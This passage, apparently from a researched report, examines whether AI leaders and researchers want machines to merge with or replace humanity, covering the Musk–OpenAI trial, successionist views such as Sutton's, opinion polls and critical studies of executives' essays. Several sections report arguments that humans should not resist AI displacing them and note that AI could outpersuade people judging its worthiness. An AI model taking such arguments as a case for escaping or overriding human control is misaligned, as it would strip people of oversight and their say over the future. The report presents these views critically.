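OpenAI says in *The truth Elon left out* that the talks ended because it refused to give Musk full control, and that it also rejected his offer to merge it into his car company, Tesla. Metz and colleagues partly support this. Four people told them that Musk planned in late 2017 to take the laboratory from its other founders and join it with Tesla. He left in February 2018. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the Daily Dot, he said when he left that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor. Late that year he wrote to OpenAI, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget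 it." Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI itself published this email in response to his lawsuit.

Each side has chosen extracts that suit its case, and a reader who saw only one side's would get a false idea of what Musk wanted. Musk's lawyers cited his remarks from 2017 to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic". OpenAI then published a longer extract from the same remarks, in which he talked about turning the nonprofit into one of two kinds of company. It also accused Musk of quoting selectively from Brockman's private journal, which his lawyers had obtained through the lawsuit.

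### The trial and its outcome

Musk filed his first complaint in a California state court on 29 February 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning an agreement to develop AGI for humanity's benefit. He later took the dispute to federal court, and the trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. He wanted more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft.

On the stand, Musk described several of his companies as ways of protecting people. He said Neuralink's goal was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis" and described SpaceX as "life insurance for life as we know it", Courthouse News reported. He said he wanted a future like *Star Trek* and feared one like *The Terminator*. The next day he testified that the other founders had wanted to "get rich", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). He also acknowledged that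 xAI is a for-profit company.

Altman testified on 12 May that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The emails and the Times investigation support the claim about a controlling stake or merger. The claim about the children rests largely on Altman's word, which Musk's lawyer tried to discredit. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that the lawyer began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." Former board members had already testified that they removed Altman in 2023 partly because of concerns about his honesty and candour.

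On 18 May the nine jurors found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that the jury decided only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict does not show whose account of the founders' motives is true.

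PBS News' *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk called the decision a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and DW quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. In June another federal judge dismissed a case in which xAI had accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

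### Private motives and public aims

Page has said little in public about what should follow humanity, and people know his views almost entirely from others' accounts of what he has said in private.

Musk's private and sworn statements largely match his public ones. When Isaacson visited him in March 2023, Musk asked what anyone could do to "assure that human consciousness survives", and he has said much the same to investors. Musk has long condemned Page for welcoming digital life, yet his own "bootloader" post of October 2026 is close to Page's argument that life must spread through the galaxy in digital form. The main difference is that Musk says he wants humans to be there too, whereas Page, in the surviving accounts, did not make that a condition.

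The private record of Altman and OpenAI's other founders is less grand than their public aims. In the emails that have surfaced from 2017, the year Altman published *The Merge*, they argued about shares, job titles and who would control AGI. They were afraid of Google at first and later of one another.

The lack of posthuman talk in those emails is weak evidence that the founders didn't have posthuman aims. Musk's lawyers would have had good use for a message in which Altman looked forward to humanity's replacement, but they were looking for broken promises about a nonprofit. Most of the founders' emails also date from 2015 to 2018, and the founders did much of their talking over dinner. Still, the emails show no sign that hopes of merging humans with machines influenced how Altman and the others set up OpenAI or fought over it.

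## How widely the aims are shared: gatherings, surveys and polls

Some people in AI want machines to take over from humanity, and a few of these successionists say so in public. Journalists have met more of them at private events, and pollsters have asked the public about superintelligence and brain implants. But there is no reliable count of successionists inside or outside the AI companies, and the essays, filings and emails of a dozen prominent people can't show how many others want the futures they describe.

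### The "Worthy Successor" meetings

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, runs a podcast and a series of events about what he calls a "worthy successor". By this he means a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future course of life. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the event. Its reporter, Sigal Samuel, had to agree to name only the keynote speakers in order to attend. She found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy.

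Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences better than any human can imagine, he saw no reason to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes".

Some of his guests were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going, and others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, and expected only a select group of humans to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

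Samuel concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her guest list is weak evidence for this, because people also go to such events out of curiosity or to disagree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to say that AI should remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which suggests that successionism is not widely held. Some guests on Faggella's podcast also disagree with him. In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats AI as a set of tools that could help people think more clearly, and his "successor" is a wiser civilisation.

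In August 2026 the Financial Times columnist John Thornhill described two more meetings of dozens of researchers, academics and philosophers, and wrote that such ideas were becoming more common in technology circles. He objected that companies were making fateful decisions about everyone's future without any mandate from society.

Samuel also links successionism to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, often on cosmic or evolutionary grounds. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. These wealthy supporters may not want humanity replaced, since an investor can like e/acc's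 support for speed and light regulation and ignore its position on biology.

### Richard Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is the most eminent scientist to defend succession in public. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He is a central figure in a Wall Street Journal essay of that year by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Price uses the term for people in AI who are untroubled by the prospect of machines displacing humanity.

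Sutton makes two separate claims. The first is that succession is going to happen, and he gave four steps for it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity and can settle how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

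The first and last steps are the most open to dispute. Governments have so far kept human cloning from taking hold without anyone speaking for all of humanity, although cloning offers far less money and military power than AI does. The last step can be disputed because the cleverest people seldom run countries, but that may not be reassuring if the gap between superintelligence and people is much wider than the gaps among people.

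Sutton also claims that people should accept the outcome. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him saying that machines may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession. This second claim doesn't follow from the four steps, because people have good reason to delay many things they cannot prevent, including their own deaths. Sutton supports it by comparing AIs to children. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

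Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". He did not say that they are, so this answer is milder than his remark about not resisting.

The comparison with children is weaker than it sounds. Parents don't want an off button for their children, but society keeps police and prisons for grown children who turn violent. Parents also expect to die before their children, but they don't expect their children to kill them.

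Samuel's deeper objection is that value is always value to someone. When someone says that a more valuable species should replace humans, she asks who it would be more valuable to. A successionist can answer that conscious AIs' lives would be valuable to the AIs themselves. If AIs can be conscious, that is a fair answer to the worry that a world without people would be worthless, but it gives people now alive no reason to accept being replaced.

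Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, adds practical objections in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025). He argues that people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that any decision to hand over the future should wait until they have. Because most people want their children to inherit the world, he thinks succession would probably require force or trickery. He also accuses successionists of defending only the claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treating it as support for whatever successor arrives if nobody intervenes.

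Kulveit's point about persuasion weakens the case for Faggella's project the most. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o became emotionally dependent on the characters it played and argued for AI rights on their behalf. Kulveit infers that AI can get better at persuading people without getting better at moral philosophy. Someone would have to judge whether a successor was worthy, and the candidate might be more persuasive than any human in history.

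### Why the idea might spread

Most of Kulveit's post concerns why people might adopt successionism, whether or not it is true. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good, but people who build advanced AI generally know the argument that it could escape human control, and they keep building it. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. He argues that an idea that removes these tensions will tend to spread, and that successionism removes many of them at once, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, then its builders are heroes and the end of human control is good news.

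Kulveit says the case for accepting humanity's replacement by machines draws on ideas that already existed. Complaints about human cruelty make the loss of humanity seem smaller, and the language of civil rights can make a preference for humans sound like bigotry. Moravec's phrase "mind children" makes machines sound like family. Claims about the direction of history make resistance look pointless.

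Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as AGI approaches. The reports of growing interest fit this, but they come from journalists who went looking for successionists, and nobody measured how common the view was ten years ago. His theory also can't show that successionism is false. Someone could explain fear of AI in a similar way, since people who fear it may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Kulveit admits that other ways to remove the same tension are more popular, such as believing that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AGI first. His theory therefore explains why successionism appeals to some builders, but it doesn't predict that most of them will adopt it.

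### What people in the laboratories say privately

The writer Jasmine Sun has had off-the-record conversations of about an hour each with researchers at the leading AI companies about their beliefs. She described what she heard in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which Qureshi (2026) summarised in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. The reason researchers gave most often for building AI was abundance. They hoped for an end to disease, very cheap goods and lives of leisure. Many also thought that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, so they might as well help it go better and own a share of the proceeds. These reasons are close to the more popular justifications on Kulveit's list.

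Sun also met a smaller group with views she calls "successionist-lite". One man at a conference workshop said that everyone else there was worried about humans' future, but he was more worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. Another told her he cared much more about what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. She describes such people as influential, but does not think most laboratory staff agree with them.

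Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that these might be men trying to sound edgy. Sun accepted that some of it was exaggeration, but said that jokes let people express things they can't say outright. She pointed to young workers who took jobs at AI companies because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" with no stake in AI, which people also half-joke about. Her example is good evidence that a half-serious belief can change what people do, but that belief is about money. She did not describe anyone who had taken a job or changed a project because they wanted AIs to inherit the world.

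In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a similar conversation she had soon after moving to San Francisco. A man who builds AI at a large company told her he expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying, which was what he feared most.

Teslo distinguishes this "handover" from successionism. In a handover, humans survive and live comfortably, but AI decides where civilisation goes. Altman compared this life to being a happy pet. She found the hope for a handover "alarmingly common", even among people who spend their careers trying to keep humanity alive. Successionism did not seem common to her, though she had overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place.

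The size of the movement therefore depends a great deal on the definition. If it includes everyone who would let a benevolent AI take charge, it may be large in San Francisco. If it includes only those who would accept human extinction, it seems to be small. (Torres objects to the word "successionism" and prefers "pro-extinctionism", which fits only the second group.)

Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it, also thinks the second group is small, though influential. He told Price that AI researchers often say at dinners and parties that a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. He had also heard people at conferences say that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

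Lanier did not name the influential believers, and those who are publicly known only partly fit his description. Sutton, as Landymore notes, does not make decisions at the big technology companies or design their models, and Faggella studies the market. Larry Page fits it better. He no longer runs Google, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still control about half of the votes at its parent company.

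Anonymity makes these remarks more candid, because staff can say things that might embarrass their employers. If the reporter is honest, an anonymous remark shows that at least one person in the industry talks this way, but not how many do. Writers remember the shocking conversations and leave out the dull ones, and readers can't check how senior a speaker is or whether two articles quote the same person. The writers' overall impressions are more useful. Price, Lanier, Sun and Teslo were all somewhat alarmed by this world, so they had little reason to play the view down, and all four thought few people held it.

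### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered what they expect to happen, not whether they would find it acceptable. The largest survey reported in Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* had more than 2,700 respondents in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 58 per cent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. A researcher who gives that answer may dread extinction, accept it or, in rare cases, look forward to it.

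The public can easily confuse the two questions. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in a widely read post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people then learned that leading researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or higher. It is reasonable to ask why anyone would build a technology with those odds. Sun's interviews suggest that most builders would cite the benefits they hope for or the competitors they fear, and few would cite a wish to be replaced.

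Faggella's own firm, Emerj, came closer to the right question in *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?*, for which it asked 32 AI researchers with doctorates whether humans would have a role once machines surpassed them. Their answers are still forecasts, and 32 people are too few to represent a field of many thousands.

No good figure exists for the share of AI researchers who would accept replacement by AI. To get one, a pollster would have to survey a random sample of researchers, promise them anonymity and ask separately about humans losing control, merging with machines and dying out. The pollster would also have to describe the successors, since someone might accept conscious and happy successors but not unconscious ones.

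### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked the general public about superintelligence and about the technology needed to merge humans with AI. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute polled Americans in the autumn of 2025. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, had asked about bans two years earlier. The Pew Research Center has asked about brain chips that would help healthy people think faster and more accurately.

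| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Future of Life Institute, same poll | 2,000 US adults | How to develop advanced AI | 5% supported fast, unregulated development |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Just over 1,000 US adults | Whether to ban AI smarter than humans | 63% supported a ban |
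| Pew, November 2021 | 10,260 US adults | Whether widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be good for society | 13% said good, 56% said bad |
| Pew, same poll | 10,260 US adults | Whether they would want such a chip themselves | 20% said yes, 78% said no |

The 64 and 63 per cent figures measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe. Many in the second group might be happy with the future Altman or Hassabis describes, so the share who reject superintelligence outright is lower than 64 per cent. The Sentience Institute asked about a ban without offering the option of waiting for proof of safety. Its 63 per cent is probably inflated because people tend to agree with proposals that pollsters put to them.

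Wording matters even more for brain implants. Only 13 per cent of Pew's respondents thought that chips to improve thinking would be good for society, but 77 per cent favoured using chips to help paralysed people move. A company and a critic could therefore cite the same survey to support opposite claims about whether the public likes brain-computer interfaces. The 13 per cent figure is the better guide to what people think of merging with AI, since people can want to help paralysed patients move without wanting anyone to become part machine.

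None of these questions is about succession, but if most Americans want to ban superhuman AI or delay it until there is proof that people can control it, very few are likely to favour letting it replace humans. The Sentience Institute also found that 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Evidently, many people can believe that an AI might deserve protection without concluding, as Faggella does, that it might deserve to take over.

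All these polls cover only the United States and predate the alarm of September 2026. The answers could be quite different in countries where people are more hopeful about AI.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in".

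The early signatories came from an unusually wide range of politics and professions. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Hundreds signed at the start, and the total later passed 100,000. Altman, Musk and Amodei did not sign.

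The list shows that people from more than one party and profession oppose building superintelligence now. It doesn't show how common that opposition is, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. It is also a poor measure of opposition to posthuman futures. A transhumanist who hopes to upload their mind in 2080 could sign the statement, and so could a successionist who wants more time to make the successor worthy.

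The demand for public buy-in is harder for a successionist to accept, because someone who thinks favouring humans is a prejudice has little reason to let humans vote on succession. Faggella himself, however, defines a worthy successor as one that people would willingly choose. Kulveit argued that succession would need force or trickery because most people would refuse it, and the polls give him some support.

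## Academic studies of what the leaders write

Academic studies of AI leaders' writing are still small. One covers fourteen texts, and another compares two essays. Both use critical discourse analysis, in which researchers read closely to see how an author's wording makes certain arrangements look natural or desirable, and who benefits. Other scholars have asked why vague promises of AGI keep attracting money, and how forecasts of superintelligence came to look scientific. None of these scholars set out to measure whether the leaders want people to merge with machines or give way to them, so their evidence about posthuman aims is indirect.

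### Fourteen texts, scored for faith in technology

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied what he calls the AI executive elite. The doctrine in his title is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve society's problems. He assembled it from four ideas of earlier critics:

- "Tech goggles" make a person see social issues as technology problems.
- "Solutionism" is the habit of expecting a single fix for a complex problem.
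- "Techno-chauvinism" is the conviction that technology beats every other approach.
- The "cult of technology" is an almost religious confidence in its power.

He began with the chief executives and chief technology officers of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). He added their counterparts at the chipmaker Nvidia, the managing partners of large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg, for a total of 19 people. In March 2025 he searched for book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words, published since 2017, in which they discussed how technology affects society, and found 32. He kept the people who had written the most, on the most separate dates, and took two texts from each. That left Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Google's chief executive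 Sundar Pichai, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

These rules stopped him from choosing only the most damning texts, but they also excluded much of the writing relevant to posthuman aims. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing eligible. *The Merge* is not in the corpus, and *The Gentle Singularity* came out three months after the search.

Pérez-Urbina coded the texts sentence by sentence. He used twelve codes for expressions of the doctrine, matching codes for statements that contradict it, and ten codes for ways of responding to concerns about AI. The table gives six of them.

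| What the author does | Code | Counts for or against the doctrine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a much better or even utopian world | Utopian Future | For | 2 |
| Treats technology as the main or inevitable engine of progress | Progress Driver | For | 2 |
| Answers a concern with a technical remedy | Tech Solution | For | 2 |
| Argues that a concern is mistaken | Refutation | For | 1 |
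| Acknowledges a risk | Risk | Against | 1 |
| Answers a concern with a remedy that is not mainly technical | Non-Tech Solution | Against | 2 |

He converted the counts to a rate per 1,000 words, multiplied them by the weights and added them up. Each text then got two scores:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

In his example, a 2,000-word text has six Progress Driver sentences, with a weight of 2, and four sentences that overrate efficiency, with a weight of 1. Counted per 1,000 words, they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If the author's responses to concerns add 2 points and everything against the doctrine totals 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

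Utopian Future and Progress Driver were by far the most common expressions of the doctrine, and ten of the fourteen texts contained both. The most common response to a concern was to acknowledge it, but in thirteen texts the author then justified, managed or resolved the concern in a way that favoured technology. The exception was Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which acknowledges no concerns. The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but scores varied widely. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* scored very high, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored heavily against it.

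The finding about risk comes partly from the scoring. An author who names a risk and then proposes a technical safeguard gets one point against the doctrine and two for it, even if the safeguard is the right answer. Refuting a bad criticism also makes an author look more like a believer.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, which Pérez-Urbina links to the commercial and political excitement that followed ChatGPT. But he preferred to choose two different kinds of text from each author, so changes over time are hard to separate from differences in occasion. Amodei's lower score comes from remarks to a summit on AI safety, and his higher one from an essay he wrote to describe AI's benefits. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience rather than a change of conviction, and with only two texts per person, the trend is weak evidence that anyone's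 convictions changed.

He coded alone and reports no check by a second coder. He also describes his paper as "an anti-TSD piece of discourse from a concerned techno-optimist" (TSD is his abbreviation for the doctrine). He is open about his position, but he already had a view about what the sentences would show when he decided which ones counted.

### From a sentence to a conclusion

His main example comes from *The Intelligence Age*. Altman writes that new abilities can let people share unimaginable prosperity, and that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". This promise of a far better world fits Utopian Future. Altman then describes how, after thousands of years of accumulated discovery, people learned to melt sand, make computer chips from it and end up with AI. He writes that this may be "the most consequential fact about all of history so far". Here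 technology drives history, which fits Progress Driver.

Pérez-Urbina concludes that two claims reinforce each other: that AI is the natural result of all human history, and that the reward will be prosperity for everyone. If both are true, enormous investment in AI looks justified and people who urge caution look like enemies of progress.

The codes fit the sentences, but the reasoning from them to the conclusion is weaker. Altman writes "can" and "may", but Pérez-Urbina argues that the declarative form of the first sentence still makes its possibilities sound likely or inevitable. Most English sentences about possibilities are declarative, so by that argument almost no hedge would work. Pérez-Urbina also argues that Altman gives agency to AI, and cites the words "AI abilities". But he added "AI" himself, in square brackets, and the subject of Altman's sentence is "we".

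Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, reads the passage about sand in much the same way. He argues that by starting with the raw material, Altman makes AI look like something humanity reached naturally and inevitably, and leaves out the companies and investors who chose to build it. This is a fair point, whatever Altman intended.

### Whether Amodei talks like a prophet

Barkett compares *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published within weeks of it in autumn 2024. He finds that both men deny being prophets but write like them, present AGI as the next stage of history, acknowledge risks but give them no weight, and make their companies seem indispensable without mentioning commercial interests. Rival companies have reasons to sound different, so he argues that the similarity must come partly from the companies' shared position and not only from the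 men who run them.

Barkett's evidence for the claim about prophecy comes almost entirely from Amodei. For Altman, Barkett cites only the sentence saying that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", which admits a risk but doesn't disown anything. At least one of the four similarities is therefore doubtful.

Amodei criticized leaders who sound like prophets for talking as if it were their mission to bring about the future single-handedly. Barkett objects that Amodei then predicts the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. But Amodei had rejected a leader's claim to a personal mission, not large predictions, and he warned readers that his own predictions would be radical.

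Barkett considers the reply that Amodei was merely hedging, as careful writers do. He proposes that a real hedge should narrow the claims that follow, admit alternatives, or still hold in the rest of the essay, and he thinks Amodei's hedges do none of these.

Amodei's confidence falls as he moves from biology to economics and then to politics. He guesses at a tenfold acceleration in biology. He is less confident about reducing poverty, and calls growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace.

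Barkett's strongest example is Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", which he reads as predicting that liberal democracy will triumph permanently. But Amodei wrote that a very difficult strategy "could optimistically lead" to such a world if democracies carried it out. He had just called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

Barkett also overstates Amodei's numbers. He gives their range as 10 to 1,000 times the normal rate of progress. Amodei's most extreme suggestion, which Amodei said might sound absurd, was 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, or 100 to 200 times the normal rate.

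The charge is more persuasive about inevitability. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything. Near the end, in a passage Barkett quotes, he says AI could bring humanity sooner to where it "was already headed". He also opens *The Adolescence of Technology* by describing the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and soon afterwards tells readers not to think about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious way". The "rite of passage" may be only a figure of speech, but the claim that nobody can stop AI is convenient for someone who builds it.

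Barkett's method makes his conclusion hard to disprove from a leader's own words. Amodei ends his first essay by hoping to play "some small role" in a better future, but Barkett says that everything before that line cancels its modesty. If both grand and modest language show that a leader is claiming a prophet's authority, no wording can be evidence against that conclusion.

Pérez-Urbina scored the same essay and judged it much more favorably. He uses it as an example of "Benign Techno-Optimism", in which counterarguments and non-technical remedies temper the author's hopes, although he suspects that such writing could also shield the industry from harsher critics. The two scholars agree about Altman but disagree about whether Amodei's concessions matter. Neither reports using a second coder, so this overlap is the closest available check on their agreement, and it gives some reason to doubt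 that their scoring is reliable.

### Promises with no fixed date

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that grand promises bring in money and weaken regulation because nobody can check them. He uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, and distinguishes it from ordinary hype, which forms around a product or breakthrough and tends to end in disappointment.

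He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep this going. Four are about AGI: what it is, what it will do, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

The uncertainty helps with fundraising. Because nobody has settled what AGI is for, each investor can imagine a different market for it. If one product disappoints, the promise of AGI still stands, since that product was never AGI. If a predicted date passes, a leader can name another. Real successes such as ChatGPT make the larger promise more believable. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology company, although researchers still disagreed about what AGI means.

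His account of regulation depends on AGI seeming both near and far off. If it is near, governments must not slow their own companies down, especially in a contest with China, and if it is far off, nobody can yet hold the companies to their promises. He also argues that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms, and make the people who build AI look like the only ones qualified to control it.

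The argument about money is plausible, but he does not test it. Investors in OpenAI were also buying into the maker of ChatGPT, so they may have been paying for an existing product. A test would compare how much companies raised after making grand promises with how much they raised after releasing successful products.

He also describes AGI as an "ever-receding technological horizon", but Hassabis has brought his forecast forward. Some forecasts also have dates that people can check, such as the 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave in 2011. The loose definition of AGI is a bigger obstacle to checking than the date, because in 2028 people could still argue about whether a particular system qualifies.

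The case about regulation is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no example of a law that companies weakened in this way, and he treats both calls for stricter rules and opposition to rules as ways for the technology elite to keep its influence. He also gets a key sequence wrong by placing the open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. The letter came out that March. He states no rule for choosing the statements he analyses, which include OpenAI's promises, and he acknowledges using ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, to find some of his sources.

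### Surveys of people who already expected AGI

Forecasts of superintelligence sound more credible when experts appear to agree with them, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how they acquired expert support. Vinge and Kurzweil had argued from history. Vinge pointed to accelerating progress, the intelligence explosion and people's desire to get ahead of competitors. Kurzweil argued that each technology eventually levels off but a faster-growing one replaces it, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He extended this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe full of intelligence, and many critics called the result religion.

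In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected these arguments and relied on expert surveys instead. He concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century, if not much sooner. Altman and Musk both endorsed the book.

Fisher and Severini object that people who already take AGI seriously are more likely to answer a survey about it. Only 31 per cent of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the polls' creators. This kind of bias could make a minority view look like a majority one. To use invented figures, suppose that 400 out of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2050 and half of them reply, while only 18 per cent of the other 600 do. Then 308 people reply, a response rate of 31 per cent, and 200 of them (65 per cent) predict AGI by 2050, compared with 40 per cent of all those invited.

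If the real surveys were biased in this way, they presented a belief about history as a statistic about expert opinion. Fisher and Severini call this likely, but they had no direct evidence of what the respondents believed. Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller had already noted the selection problem. Even if the surveys were biased, their results could still turn out to be right.

Sceptics have made poor forecasts too. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and predicted that use would settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising.

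They also find the older arguments in the leaders' own writing. In 2021 Altman proposed a "Moore's Law for everything", extending the regular doubling of components on a chip to technology in general. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman distances himself from believers in the singularity but treats exponential growth as beyond doubt. Yet Pérez-Urbina found that Suleyman's 2024 article on containing AI tended to oppose the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine. These findings can both be correct, because a person can be certain that powerful AI is coming and still doubt that technology alone will make it go well.

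### What a better study would do

The two studies of leaders' texts both use samples that favour grand statements. Pérez-Urbina kept the executives who wrote most about technology and society, and Barkett chose two essays because they were their companies' fullest visions of the future. Neither study shows how often the leaders make such statements. Pérez-Urbina also did not code for merger, succession or settling space, so an author could score very high by promising only better schools and medicine.

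A better corpus would include everything a leader has said in public, or a random sample of it, including dull interviews and investor calls as well as essays. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) covers 454 OpenAI documents, 424 of them web articles, which shows that a much larger collection is practical. But those documents come from OpenAI's website and research publications, so they leave out *The Merge* and the other posts on Altman's personal blog.

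At least two people should then code the texts separately, without knowing what the researchers hope to find. The researchers could remove speakers' names and replace words such as "AGI" with "the technology". They should also report agreement beyond chance, usually with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters because most sentences in a long essay would receive no code, so coders would often agree by chance. If two coders agreed on 90 per cent of sentences when chance alone would produce 85 per cent agreement, their kappa would be 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.33, which is poor.

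Better coding still wouldn't reveal what a leader believes, since a sincere believer and a cynical publicist could write the same essay. Pérez-Urbina says his scores do not measure anyone's beliefs objectively, and Barkett says his method cannot show whether readers are persuaded. Coders can record whether a leader presents something as a forecast, a hope or an aim, but researchers would have to compare the words with private messages, spending and hiring to learn whether the leader means it.

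The most useful addition would be a comparison with other industries. Barkett concedes that he has no contrasting case, because he thinks no other company is in quite the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers could still ask several coders to read unattributed statements by AI leaders and by executives in biotechnology or nuclear fusion, who also need investors and promise to change the world. If those executives combine utopia and inevitability just as often, the pattern comes from running an ambitious company and reveals little about AI. If the coders find discussion of what should come after humanity only in the AI leaders' statements, that would be much stronger evidence that their aims are unusual.

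## Explanations of the aims: ideology, religion, salesmanship or sincere belief

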